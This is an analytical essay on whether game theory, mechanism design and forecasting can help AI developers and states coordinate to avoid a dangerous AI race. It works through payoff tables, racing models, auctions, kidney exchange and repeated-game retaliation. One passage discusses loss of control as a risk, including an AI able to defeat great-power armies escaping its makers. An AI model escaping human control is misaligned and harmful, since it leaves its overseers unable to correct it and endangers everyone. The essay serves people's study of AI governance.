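# Whether game theory, mechanism design and forecasting make coordination on AI tractable

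## The coordination problem in AI development and the three tools applied to it

A coordination problem arises when parties acting separately end up with a worse outcome for all of them than they would get by acting together. The development of artificial intelligence (AI) involves several such problems. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, may each prefer that the whole industry move more carefully, but each has reason to move less carefully if it expects its rivals to do so. Governments are in much the same position with one another.

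Three tools bear on coordination problems in AI development. Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Mechanism design is the study of how to set rules that lead self-interested parties, each with private information, to bring about a desired result. Forecasting assigns numerical probabilities to future events and scores them once the outcomes are known. Whether these tools make coordination on AI tractable depends partly on what they are expected to do, because a theory can explain a deadlock well without showing how to end it.

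### Who has to coordinate, and on what

The most public dispute is about the pace of development. In September 2026, several heads of American AI companies publicly supported slowing down. The obstacle, according to Fudenberg and Koh (2026) in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, is that a company may expect its competitors to keep going even if it eases off itself. Companies also decide how much effort to put into safety and how long to test a model before release, and in both decisions caution takes time that a competitor can use.

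States worry about their relative military and economic standing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports the usual objection to a moratorium, that the United States would fall behind if it stopped while China continued. An agreement would require inspections, since neither side can take the other's word for what happens in its data centres. It would probably also require sharing some of the gains, since a country that expects nothing from the winner has little reason to hold back.

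Regulators face a different problem because the firms they regulate know far more about their own models than the regulators do. Finally, citizens have a problem among themselves. Safer AI would protect everyone, including people who contributed nothing towards it, and economists call such a benefit a public good. *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to that year's economics Nobel, describes the economist Paul Samuelson's 1954 conjecture that each person gains by pretending to care less about a collective activity than he really does.

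### Race or restrain

Suppose there are two developers, A and B. Each can race, which means developing AI as fast as possible, or restrain itself, which means advancing its capabilities no faster than safety work advances. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second; higher is better.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, although they would have gotten 3 each if both had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Its only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone, is for both to race.

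If a single reckless developer is enough to cause a disaster that hits both, racing ahead alone is worth less, and each 4 in the table becomes a 2. A now does better by holding back if its rival does (3 rather than 2), but still does better by racing if its rival races (2 rather than 1). The game now has two Nash equilibria, mutual restraint and mutual racing. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after the story of two hunters who can catch a stag only together, though either can catch a hare alone.

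In a stag hunt, A's choice depends on how likely it thinks B is to hold back. If A puts that probability at *p*, and the payoffs are amounts rather than just a ranking, restraint has an expected payoff of 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*. Racing gives A 2 whatever B does, so A holds back if *p* is above one half. If the payoff for being left behind is −3 instead of 1, the expected payoff of restraint falls to 6*p* − 3, and A holds back only if *p* is above five-sixths. Both sides still want mutual restraint as much as before, but each needs to be much more confident that the other will hold back.

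The third game, chicken, replaces 2, 2 in the original table with 0, 0, so both sides get their worst result if both race. A still prefers to race if its rival holds back, but if its rival races, A now prefers to give way and take 1. Two of the equilibria are the cells in which exactly one side races. The danger lies in the contest over who yields, because each side gains if it can convince the other that it will never slow down. In a third equilibrium, each side chooses at random and races half the time, so both race, with the worst result, one time in four.

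Much of the argument about AI is over which of these tables applies. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of strategic scenarios for testing AI models, treats capability races as a prisoner's dilemma, brinkmanship as chicken and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, which suggests that no single table fits every case. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that accelerating is the better choice in a race whatever competitors do, because it wins a decisive lead if they hold back and avoids obsolescence if they do not. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that the case for racing to build artificial general intelligence has the form of a prisoner's dilemma but disputes the payoffs. It argues that advocates overestimate the benefits of winning and underestimate the risks, and that one side's racing makes the other side more likely to race. The table cannot represent this last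 effect, because it assumes that each side chooses without seeing the other's move.

The measures needed for coordination depend on whether AI development is a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, credible information about the other side may be enough. Such information doesn't help in a prisoner's dilemma, because racing is the better choice even against a rival certain to hold back. Coordination then requires changing the payoffs or having the parties interact repeatedly.

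### Changing the rules

Mechanism design changes the payoffs. Leonid Hurwicz, who founded the field, described a mechanism as a system in which participants send messages and a fixed rule turns them into an outcome. The messages may be false because they concern private information, such as what a licence is worth to a bidder or how dangerous a company believes its model to be. A mechanism is incentive-compatible if telling the truth, or following the rules, is each participant's best choice. It meets the participation constraint if each participant does at least as well by joining as by staying out.

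A second-price auction has both properties. Suppose three firms want one licence, which is worth 10 to the first, 7 to the second and 4 to the third. Each submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If each firm bids what the licence is worth to it, the first firm wins, pays 7 and gains 3. Bidding 8 would not have lowered its price, and bidding 6 would have lost it the licence. The second firm could win by bidding 11, but it would pay 10 for something worth 7. No firm does better by lying, and since losers pay nothing, an honest bidder never ends up worse off than if it had not taken part.

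Public goods are harder to coordinate on. Suppose three developers consider a shared testing centre that costs 9 and is worth 5, 4 and 3 to them. Its total value is 12, so it is worth building. In the early 1970s, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves found a rule that gets honest answers. The parties build the centre if their reported values add up to more than the cost, and each pays the cost minus the total value the others report. No party can lower its own fee by understating its value. But the fees here are 2, 1 and 0, which add up to only 3, so an outsider has to pay the other 6.

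The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains that later designs balance the budget but violate the participation constraint, so some parties would rather stay out. When joining is voluntary and the decision must be unanimous, the chance of funding a public good falls towards zero as the number of parties grows, sometimes even when everyone knows that all could gain. The Academy connects this result with economic history, noting that French villages required unanimity to drain marshes and enclose fields, while English villages did not and acted much earlier. For AI, it helps that there are few frontier developers, but nobody can compel states to join an agreement.

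Like environmental agencies, AI regulators depend on private information held by the companies they regulate. The Nobel Prize's *The Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences in Memory of Alfred Nobel* for 2007 explains that a company claiming high costs of cutting emissions must be made to accept a low level of activity, or every company will make the same claim. Tshilidzi Marwala proposes something simpler for AI in *Cutting the Cake of AI Governance*, a short essay published by United Nations University in March 2026. When one person cuts a cake and the other chooses a slice, the cutter has reason to cut fairly. Similarly, a developer would disclose its model's risks and propose ways of testing it, and the regulator would pick the strictest. The analogy is weaker than it looks, because both people can see the slices, whereas a developer that hides a flaw can propose only tests that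 would miss it.

### Scoring a probability

All of these calculations depend on probabilities, such as how likely a rival is to hold back or how likely a race is to end in disaster. Forecasting provides estimates of these probabilities and a way to find out whose estimates deserve attention.

The Brier score is the squared difference between each forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over the questions. If a forecaster gives a 90 percent chance that a certain company will release a model by June, 20 percent that two governments will sign an inspection agreement this year and 70 percent that a certain bill will pass, and only the model release happens, the squared differences are 0.01, 0.04 and 0.49. The average is 0.18, nearly all of it from the bill. A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster who answers 50 percent to every question scores 0.25.

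The score rewards honesty, as the second-price auction does. Someone who believes an event has a 70 percent chance of happening expects a penalty of 0.21 for saying so, 0.25 for saying 90 percent and 0.30 for claiming certainty.

A forecaster is well calibrated if stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 70 percent of the events given a 70 percent chance happen. Three questions are far too few to judge this, and even a perfectly calibrated forecast can be uninformative. If 30 of 100 events happen, a person who says 30 percent every time has perfect calibration and a Brier score of 0.21, but hasn't shown which events are more likely. Suppose a second person gives 40 of the events a 60 percent chance, and 24 of them happen, and gives the other 60 a 10 percent chance, and 6 of them happen. This person is also perfectly calibrated, but has a better Brier score of 0.15. For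 a decision about AI, most of the value comes from this added ability to separate likelier events from less likely ones, which is called discrimination.

### Auctions and kidney exchange

Outside AI, mechanism design has a measurable record in spectrum auctions. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses the American airwaves, held its first auctions in July 1994. The FCC's *Completed Spectrum Auctions* lists $617 million for ten licences in the first auction and $7 billion for 99 licences in the fourth, which closed in March 1995. *'The Greatest Auction Ever'*, Stoughton's interview with Paul Milgrom, reports that American spectrum auctions had raised over $100 billion by the time it was published. Milgrom shared the 2020 economics Nobel with Robert Wilson for their work on auctions.

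Textbook auction theory could not be applied directly because it mostly had bidders name a price for every combination of goods they might win, and 100 licences allow 2¹⁰⁰ combinations (more than 10³⁰). Milgrom and his collaborators worked on formats that reveal just enough information and need only feasible computations. In 2016–17 the FCC ran two linked auctions at once, subject to over a million constraints on interference. It paid television stations $10 billion to give up frequencies and sold licences to phone companies for about $20 billion.

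Kidney exchange works without money, since paying donors is illegal almost everywhere. A patient may have a willing donor whose kidney is incompatible. Two such pairs can swap donors, and a clearinghouse finds the swaps. Economists helped design one in New England in the mid-2000s. According to the *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report* by Lentine, Smith and colleagues, exchanges accounted for 23.4 percent of the 6,419 living-donor kidney transplants in the United States in 2024, or about 1,500.

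The participation constraint is still a problem. Agarwal, Ashlagi and colleagues (2019), in *Market Failure in Kidney Exchange*, found that hospitals arranged most exchange transplants themselves and bypassed the national platforms, which rewarded them poorly for submitting patients and donors. They estimated that fixing this could raise the number of transplants by 30 to 63 percent. Kidneys also remain scarce. Ashlagi and Roth (2026), in *Organ Allocation and Transplantation*, count 27,574 kidney transplants of all kinds in the United States in 2025, against more than 500,000 people on dialysis.

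In both cases it helped that an authority set the rules, or at least could adopt them. Neenan (2026), in *AWS-3 Auction Concludes With Bids Totalling $3.5 billion*, notes that the FCC's power to auction lapsed in 2023, and good design could not make up for that. The sale of June 2026, in which 17 bidders offered more than $3.5 billion for 200 licences, was the first in four years, according to the FCC (2026). It also helped that the designers could repeat their work, correct mistakes, and measure results in dollars or transplants. Sönmez (2024), in *Minimalist Market Design*, adds that decision makers commissioned many of the best-known designs and were therefore ready for change. Sönmez himself worked as an outside critic and still helped bring about reforms, in Boston's schools and the US Army among other places, but there too an institution had the power to adopt the changes.

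AI meets these conditions in some cases but not others. A national regulator can set rules for the firms on its territory, but no one has that authority over the United States and China. A disaster that ends the game leaves no second round, and a year without one is little evidence of whether a precaution worked.

### Four tests of tractability

"Tractable" can mean anything from "understood" to "solved", so it helps to put four separate questions to each tool:

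1. Does it diagnose the problem, showing why the parties fail to reach a result they all prefer?
2. Does it yield a design, a set of rules that would lead them there?
3. Can that design run on the information and the means of enforcement that actually exist?
4. Does it change what people do?

Kidney exchange passes the first three tests but only partly passes the fourth, as the hospitals' behaviour shows. The impossibility results on public goods do very well on the first test, but their implications for the second are mostly negative.

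The optimistic answer is that the race is closer to a stag hunt than its participants think, or is becoming one. Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium will serve each state's own interest as states come to see losing control of superintelligence, AI far beyond human performance, as more harmful. On this view, states would then mainly need assurance that others will comply. Better inspection, well-made promises and trustworthy forecasts could provide it, and people know how to build these or could learn to.

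Sceptics reply that the payoffs still favour whoever accelerates. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, thinks the industry's competing incentives may prevent a slowdown even as its leaders ask for one (Martin, *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, September 2026). On this view, the tools easily pass the first test and often pass the second, but fail the third and fourth because the parties whose secrets and consent a design requires have the most to gain from withholding them.

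## When restraint is in a racer's own interest

Optimists and sceptics about coordination disagree mainly about payoffs. Several models derive those payoffs from the size of the prize, the chance of a disaster, and the speed a developer gives up by being careful. In the simplest versions, each side chooses once, so nobody can retaliate or inspect. The models produce opposite results on whether a self-interested state would ever hold back, mostly because they differ in a few inputs.

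### Cutting corners to finish first

Most later work starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a given capability and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, the resulting disaster affects everyone.

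A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the follower can overtake only by dropping its own safety level below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth just under *s* − Δ to the follower, since that is its chance of avoiding a disaster. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The follower therefore overtakes if *s* − Δ is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), or *s* > Δ/*e*. To stay in front, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or 1 if its lead is larger than *e*. Armstrong and colleagues give this result.

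If the leader is ahead by 0.3 and *e* is 0.5, its safety level is 0.6, which leaves a 40 percent chance of disaster. The follower could overtake at a safety level of 0.3, but conceding is also worth 0.3 (0.6 × 0.5), so it has no reason to try. If *e* is 1, conceding is worth nothing, and the leader has to lower its safety level to 0.3, where the follower could catch up only by abandoning precautions altogether. The chance of disaster rises to 70 percent, although neither team has become more capable.

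The model also covers more teams and less information. Capabilities range evenly between 0 and a maximum, and the higher the maximum, the more skill counts relative to corner-cutting. With a maximum of 2, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
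| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity and more teams make the race more dangerous, and, surprisingly, so does more knowledge of where the teams stand. A team that doesn't know its position gains little from a small cut in safety, because the cut raises its odds of winning only slightly and adds risk in every case where it would have won anyway. Once everyone can see that second place is close, the leader knows that it has to give up safety to stay ahead.

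There are exceptions. When enmity is low and skill counts for little, it can be safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own. With two teams, an enmity of 0.2 and a maximum capability of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 35 percent if they know each other's capabilities and 72 percent if each knows only its own. Extra teams can also reduce the danger when each knows only its own capability and skill counts for a lot, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom beats many others.

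The 2013 paper described near-total ignorance as close to the real situation, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Frontier developers now release models and publish benchmark scores, so they are much nearer the right-hand column.

The finding need not conflict with the stag hunt, because the two involve different kinds of information. In a stag hunt, credible information about whether a rival is holding back may be all that is missing, while the danger here comes from knowing how close the rival is. Inspectors who counted the chips in a data centre would probably find out both. As Armstrong and colleagues point out, secrecy makes trust harder to build, so it is not a simple remedy.

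### When disaster is worse than defeat

In this model a single number, *e*, has to cover both how much a team minds losing and how much it fears a disaster, and at *e* = 1 the two are equally bad. Roussel and colleagues separate them, so a state can put the value of defeat at zero and still regard a disaster as far worse. In their model, two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause, and four variables determine what they get:

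- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1, and a rival's safe win is worth 1 − *W*.
- The cost of losing control, *C*, falls on both states and can be larger than 1.
- The capability gap, Δ, is the frontrunner's lead.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how much a lead or a sprint matters. The higher it is, the less either decides who wins.

If a racing state wins, there is a 15 percent chance that it loses control. This figure is based on surveys of AI researchers, though none of the cited surveys gives it directly. A pausing state that wins is assumed to face no such risk. The pause is temporary, so one of the states still ends up with superintelligence, but with every precaution taken. Assuming zero risk favors the pause, because it requires that extra time would make superintelligence completely safe.

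Suppose the two states are level, the winner takes everything (*W* = 1) and σ is 0.1. Racing against a state that pauses then raises the chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent. The table gives one state's expected payoff for three values of *C*.

| *C* | Both pause | Race while the rival pauses | Pause while the rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.45 | −0.06 | 0.13 |
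| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 |

In this model, victory is worth 1, a rival's safe victory is worth 0, and losing control is worth less than 0. If losing control is worth −1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is better whatever the rival does. At −2 it is a stag hunt, in which pausing is better only if the rival also pauses. At −10, pausing is better even if the rival races. The changes come at about −1.6 and −8.9.

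Roussel and colleagues call the region where both states race Preemption, the stag hunt region Trust, and the region where both pause Safe Harmony. The fourth region, Subversion, appears when one state is ahead. Suppose its lead is 0.2, which gives it an 88 percent chance of winning if both states make the same choice. At a cost of 2, the frontrunner pauses whatever its rival does, because it will probably win anyway and doesn't want to gamble. The laggard races, because its best chance of winning is to race while the frontrunner pauses. At a cost of 5, the laggard pauses too, and neither state has to trust the other.

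When the two states are level, the cost also determines how sure each must be that the other will pause before it should pause too. The threshold is 79 percent at a cost of 2 and 20 percent at a cost of 5.

### Whether holding back alone makes anyone safer

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), of the American research organisation RAND, use a simpler model in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. Exactly one of them will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most tasks. That country gets a payoff of *A* and the other gets *B*. If only one country accelerates, the slower one has a chance *x*, less than one half, of building AGI first. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by *c*.

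Accelerating alone therefore gains a country (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and costs it *c*. If *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.3, the gain is 0.2 × 8, or 1.6. If *c* is 1, the country is better off accelerating alone, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is 2, it is worse off, and the game is a stag hunt.

Mutual acceleration remains an equilibrium however large the loss *c* is. Once one country accelerates, both lose *c* whatever the other does, so the other can gain its 1.6 by accelerating too. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, by contrast, a state that pauses alone still has some chance of winning, and if it wins there is no disaster. Pausing alone therefore lowers the risk of disaster, and a state that fears disaster enough will do it.

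A high cost still helps in the RAND model, because it reduces the trust required. A country does better by keeping to the baseline if the probability that the other country does the same is above 1.6/*c*. This threshold is 80 percent if the cost is 2 and 16 percent if it is 10. Abraham and colleagues also mention, but do not analyze, the possibility that a second accelerating country might add to the danger. If the first adds less than 1.6 to each country's expected cost and the second adds more than 1.6, the game becomes chicken.

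The gloomiest verdict comes from Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Here the race is already under way, and each side is deciding whether to deploy its AGI before the other does. The AGI is worth *V* and costs *I* to deploy. It is safe with probability π, and if it isn't, each side suffers a loss of *D*. In the simplest case the follower gets no share of the prize, which gives these expected payoffs:

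- Leader: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- Follower: −(1 − π)*D*

The expected loss from a disaster appears in both lines, so it drops out when a developer compares leading with following. Suppose π is 0.8, *I* is 1 and *D* is 100. Leading is better than following if *V* is above 1.25, but deploying has a positive expected value for the leader only if *V* is above 26.25. Tan calls the range between those values the "suicide region", where a rational developer deploys even though it expects a loss. If *D* rises to 1,000, the upper limit rises to 251.25 but the lower one stays at 1.25, so a worse disaster enlarges the region without deterring any developer from deploying.

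The incentive to go first is stronger if each developer believes it is more careful than its rival. Suppose each puts its own chance of a safe deployment at 80 percent and its rival's at 70 percent. With *D* at 100, that difference adds 10 to the value of going first, and a larger *D* would add more. The developers most afraid of a catastrophe then have the most reason to hurry. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI.

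The algebra is right, but the result depends on what happens if a developer waits. Tan gives the follower the same chance of disaster as the leader, which in effect assumes that the rival deploys at the same moment and just as unsafely. This corresponds to setting the probability that the other side holds back to zero in the RAND model, where no loss, however large, would then justify restraint. If waiting led the rival to wait too, both would have longer for safety research, the chance of disaster would fall, and *D* would no longer cancel. Tan accepts this contrast with Abraham and colleagues, describing their model as one of the choice before a race starts. The suicide region is therefore a good description of the last weeks of a race between developers who no longer expect each other to hold back, but a much weaker forecast of what governments will do years earlier.

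### The argument for racing, turned around

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from the premises of those who want the United States to race: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and care above all about their own survival. They argue that if these premises are true, racing exposes a state to three dangers.

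One risk of racing is war. An AI that could overcome a nuclear deterrent would look to a rival like a threat to its existence, and the rival would have reason to attack the data centres before the work was finished. A state could race without much risk of attack in only three cases. Its rivals might not understand what was coming, but then it would have no one to race against. It might be able to hide the project, but that would mean keeping a huge project secret. Or its rivals might think they could win, but then the race would be so close that nobody would have time for safety.

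Another danger is loss of control. An AI able to defeat the armies of the great powers would be just as dangerous to its makers if it escaped them. The sudden jump in ability that would give them a decisive advantage would also leave little time to work out how to control it. The last danger is that the few people in command of such a system could overpower their own country's institutions.

From this they conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, their term for a stag hunt. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, racing alone 2, racing together 1 and holding back alone 0. (Their table swaps the payoffs for racing alone and holding back alone, but the text makes the intended order clear.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is greater than one in nine. The threshold is this low because the illustration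 makes mutual restraint so much better than any other outcome.

In another of their examples, restraint is the riskier choice. The United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it stops, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one, leading either to loss of control or to Chinese domination, which it considers equally bad. A state that cares only about its survival would therefore go ahead. An agreement would reverse that choice only if its inspections and penalties brought the 20 percent risk below 10 percent.

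The risk of war is also open to dispute. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which states that were falling behind regularly resorted to force. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless, though they think this could change if one side's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. The danger to democracy gives citizens a reason to oppose a race, but the model assumes a state that cares only about its own survival, and such a state might not count harm to democracy as a loss.

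### What decides the verdict

In these models, whether restraint is in a racer's own interest depends mostly on how bad each side thinks losing control would be, how much the winner gets, and how close the race is.

The cost of losing control affects a decision only if the people deciding believe in it. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly do, and point to open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park and President Biden's executive order on AI safety that year. This evidence is weak, because President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, and polls showing public worry don't show how a government would weigh a catastrophe against defeat by China. One doubter is also enough to prevent mutual restraint. In the RAND example, a country that puts the cost at 1 accelerates whatever its rival does, and a rival that puts it at 2 and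 knows the first country's estimate accelerates too.

The size of the prize matters in every model. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, if *W* falls from 1 to 0.7 for two level states, a mutual pause becomes stable at a cost of about 0.8 instead of 1.6. In Tan's model, the suicide region disappears if the follower gets half the prize. It is unclear whether the real prize is close to winner-takes-all. Rendall and colleagues report arguments that the first state to reach superintelligence could take over the world. But they also note that espionage might soon wipe out its lead and that, according to the political scientist James Fearon, countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence. Abraham and colleagues add that a country may do well by coming second and learning from the first, which would make the case for racing much weaker.

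The closeness of the race has a less obvious effect. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a bigger lead makes the winner safer because it has room to be more cautious. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a bigger lead lets the frontrunner relax but can push the laggard to gamble. American restrictions on chip exports to China could therefore give American developers room to be careful, but they could also convince China that only a reckless sprint would close the gap. Nobody knows exactly how close the race is. As Rendall and colleagues observe, AI is much harder to count than missiles or planes, so both sides can believe they are ahead.

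Technological uncertainty can encourage restraint, because a sprint is less tempting if it may not decide the race. In the example of two states that are level in the race, raising σ from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the cost at which a mutual pause is stable to about 0.8, and the cost at which a state would pause alone from 8.9 to 2.2.

### Models that return their assumptions

An obvious objection is that these models' conclusions follow from their assumptions, so anyone who already has an opinion about racing can choose a model that supports it. *The Tragedy of Productivity* is clearly open to this objection. It defines a tragedy by five conditions, one of which is that each party does better by defecting whatever the others do, then judges that AI development meets all five and is therefore a tragedy. Katzke and Futerman assume that both states strongly prefer mutual restraint and find that restraint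 is possible, while Tan assumes that the rival won't wait and finds that waiting is pointless.

A model can still be useful without settling the question if it shows which assumption the answer depends on. In these models, whether racing is always the better choice depends on the size of a few numbers, and for some values that people seriously propose, it isn't. *The Selfish Moratorium*, from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, presents the work of Roussel and colleagues to general readers. It claims only that a pause can be in a state's interest, and leaves open whether one is today. Some results also surprised the people who derived them. Armstrong and colleagues derived the danger of knowing a rival's strength from the way teams compete, rather than assuming it.

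The reply answers the charge that the models are empty, but it doesn't make them good at prediction. No one can measure the harm from losing control on a scale where victory is worth 1, yet whether racing is the better choice depends on whether that harm is 1 or 2. The models also treat each state as a single person with settled preferences. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that in the United States the governing party also wants to win the next election, which may lead it to make choices that are bad for the country in the long run. For these reasons, the models are more useful for identifying what an agreement would have to change than for estimating how likely one is.

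### Talking a race into existence

A more awkward objection is that calling AI development a race is itself risky. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* that this rhetoric could, among other risks, encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance. The rhetoric has since grown louder. In September 2026 President Trump declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

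Such talk hardly matters in a prisoner's dilemma, but it can decide the outcome of a stag hunt. Take the two evenly matched states with a cost of 2, where each should pause only if it is at least 79 percent sure that the other will pause. If speeches and newspaper advertisements lower American confidence in Chinese restraint from 85 to 70 percent, the United States does better to race. China then has good reason to race too, and the warnings of a race come true. Talk can also change the game by persuading both governments that the winner takes everything.

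There is evidence that talk of an AI race with China is exaggerated. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article based on research with Ó hÉigeartaigh, describes how American companies have used the Chinese threat to argue for government contracts and against regulation. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had begun a "Manhattan Project" for AGI, and one official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. China's main AI strategy doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. Its five-year plan of March 2026 says only that the country will explore ways to develop general AI, and the government has made no concerted effort to centralize computing power, which a state-run AGI project would require.

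Transformer also reports an example of the harm. In July 2025, during an AI conference in Shanghai, the White House published an action plan, which it opened by stating that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. A Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

The answer to this objection is that some of the competition is real. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh noted in 2018 that companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and that China had announced that it meant to lead the world in AI. Transformer accepts that some of those who warn about China are sincere, and notes that the heads of several Chinese AI companies say they want to build AGI. Roussel and colleagues mention that the head of Alibaba announced a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. But according to Transformer,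 Chinese companies still invest only a fraction of what American ones do.

On balance, the objection is strong against the claim that the United States must race to superintelligence because China is already doing so. Rendall and colleagues concluded in October 2026 that China did not yet appear determined to race, and advised the United States not to provoke it into one. The objection has much less force against the claim that American companies are racing one another. They compete for the same customers, researchers and investors, and would continue to do so even if politicians stopped mentioning China.

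## Keeping a slowdown going: retaliation, monitoring and verification

AI developers can retaliate against a rival that breaks a slowdown. A company that broke one in spring would face the same rivals in autumn, and they could speed up too. Game theorists call this a repeated game. It can sustain restraint where a single round could not, because nobody can respond to a betrayal when each side chooses only once.

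Suppose two sides play the earlier prisoner's dilemma every year. Each gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race, and a side that races alone gets 4. Each side values next year's payoff at 0.9 of this year's. Both follow a rule called a grim trigger, which means each holds back as long as the other does and races forever once the other races. Cheating then gains 1 in the first year and loses 1 in every later year, and those later losses are worth 9 today. Restraint holds as long as both sides value next year's payoff at least half as much as this year's. No court has to enforce the threat, because racing is the best reply to a rival that races.

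Slow discovery weakens the threat, since the cheater collects 4 every year until the other side notices. The threat is still enough to sustain restraint with a delay of up to six years if the weight is 0.9, or up to three years if it is 0.8.

The threat of retaliation fails if both sides know which round is the last. If the game ends in year ten, neither side has a reason to hold back that year, because no punishment can follow. Neither then has a reason to hold back in year nine, since both will stop holding back in year ten anyway, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. A race that one side can win outright has a last round of this kind.

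### Two firms that can change speed

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh analyze what retaliation can achieve in an AI race. Two firms each choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any moment. A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. Disaster cannot happen while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, a disaster can strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, or rate at which disaster arrives, stays level or rises as the firm gets further above the threshold.

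A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together. Firms discount future profits at rate *r*. They ignore harm to anyone else, and Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if firms counted it.

Pacing means that both firms advance at speed *g*, exactly along the threshold. Suppose α = 2, β = 1, *g* = 0.5 and the discount rate *r* = 3, with a constant hazard of 0.9 above the threshold. If both firms pace, their profits grow at 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5. After discounting at 3, a profit stream that starts at 1 shrinks at 2.5 and is worth 1/2.5 = 0.4. If both race, profits grow at 1, but the hazard acts as extra discounting. The stream shrinks at 3 − 1 + 0.9 = 2.9 and is worth 1/2.9, or about 0.345, so both firms do better if both pace.

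Whether they manage it depends on two cutoffs. The lower one, (1 − *g*)(α − β), is the extra profit growth both firms get when they both race instead of both pacing. The upper one, (1 − *g*)α, is the extra growth a leading firm gets by racing instead of pacing while its rival's behavior stays the same. Fudenberg and Koh compare these cutoffs with the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would give racing the same value as it has under the actual pattern of risk. They first consider strategies that depend only on the current positions of the two firms and the safety threshold.

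| Effective hazard | With α = 2, β = 1, *g* = 0.5 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint pacing is not |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing are both equilibria |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Above 1 | Pacing is an equilibrium and racing at every stage is not |

Firms in the top row have no coordination problem with each other. At a hazard of 0.4, racing is worth 0.417 to each firm and pacing is worth 0.4, so both prefer to race, even though the chance of a disaster within one unit of time is about a third. The firms bear only part of the damage, and the people who bear the rest have no say. Neither firm wants an agreement, so any restraint would have to come from outside.

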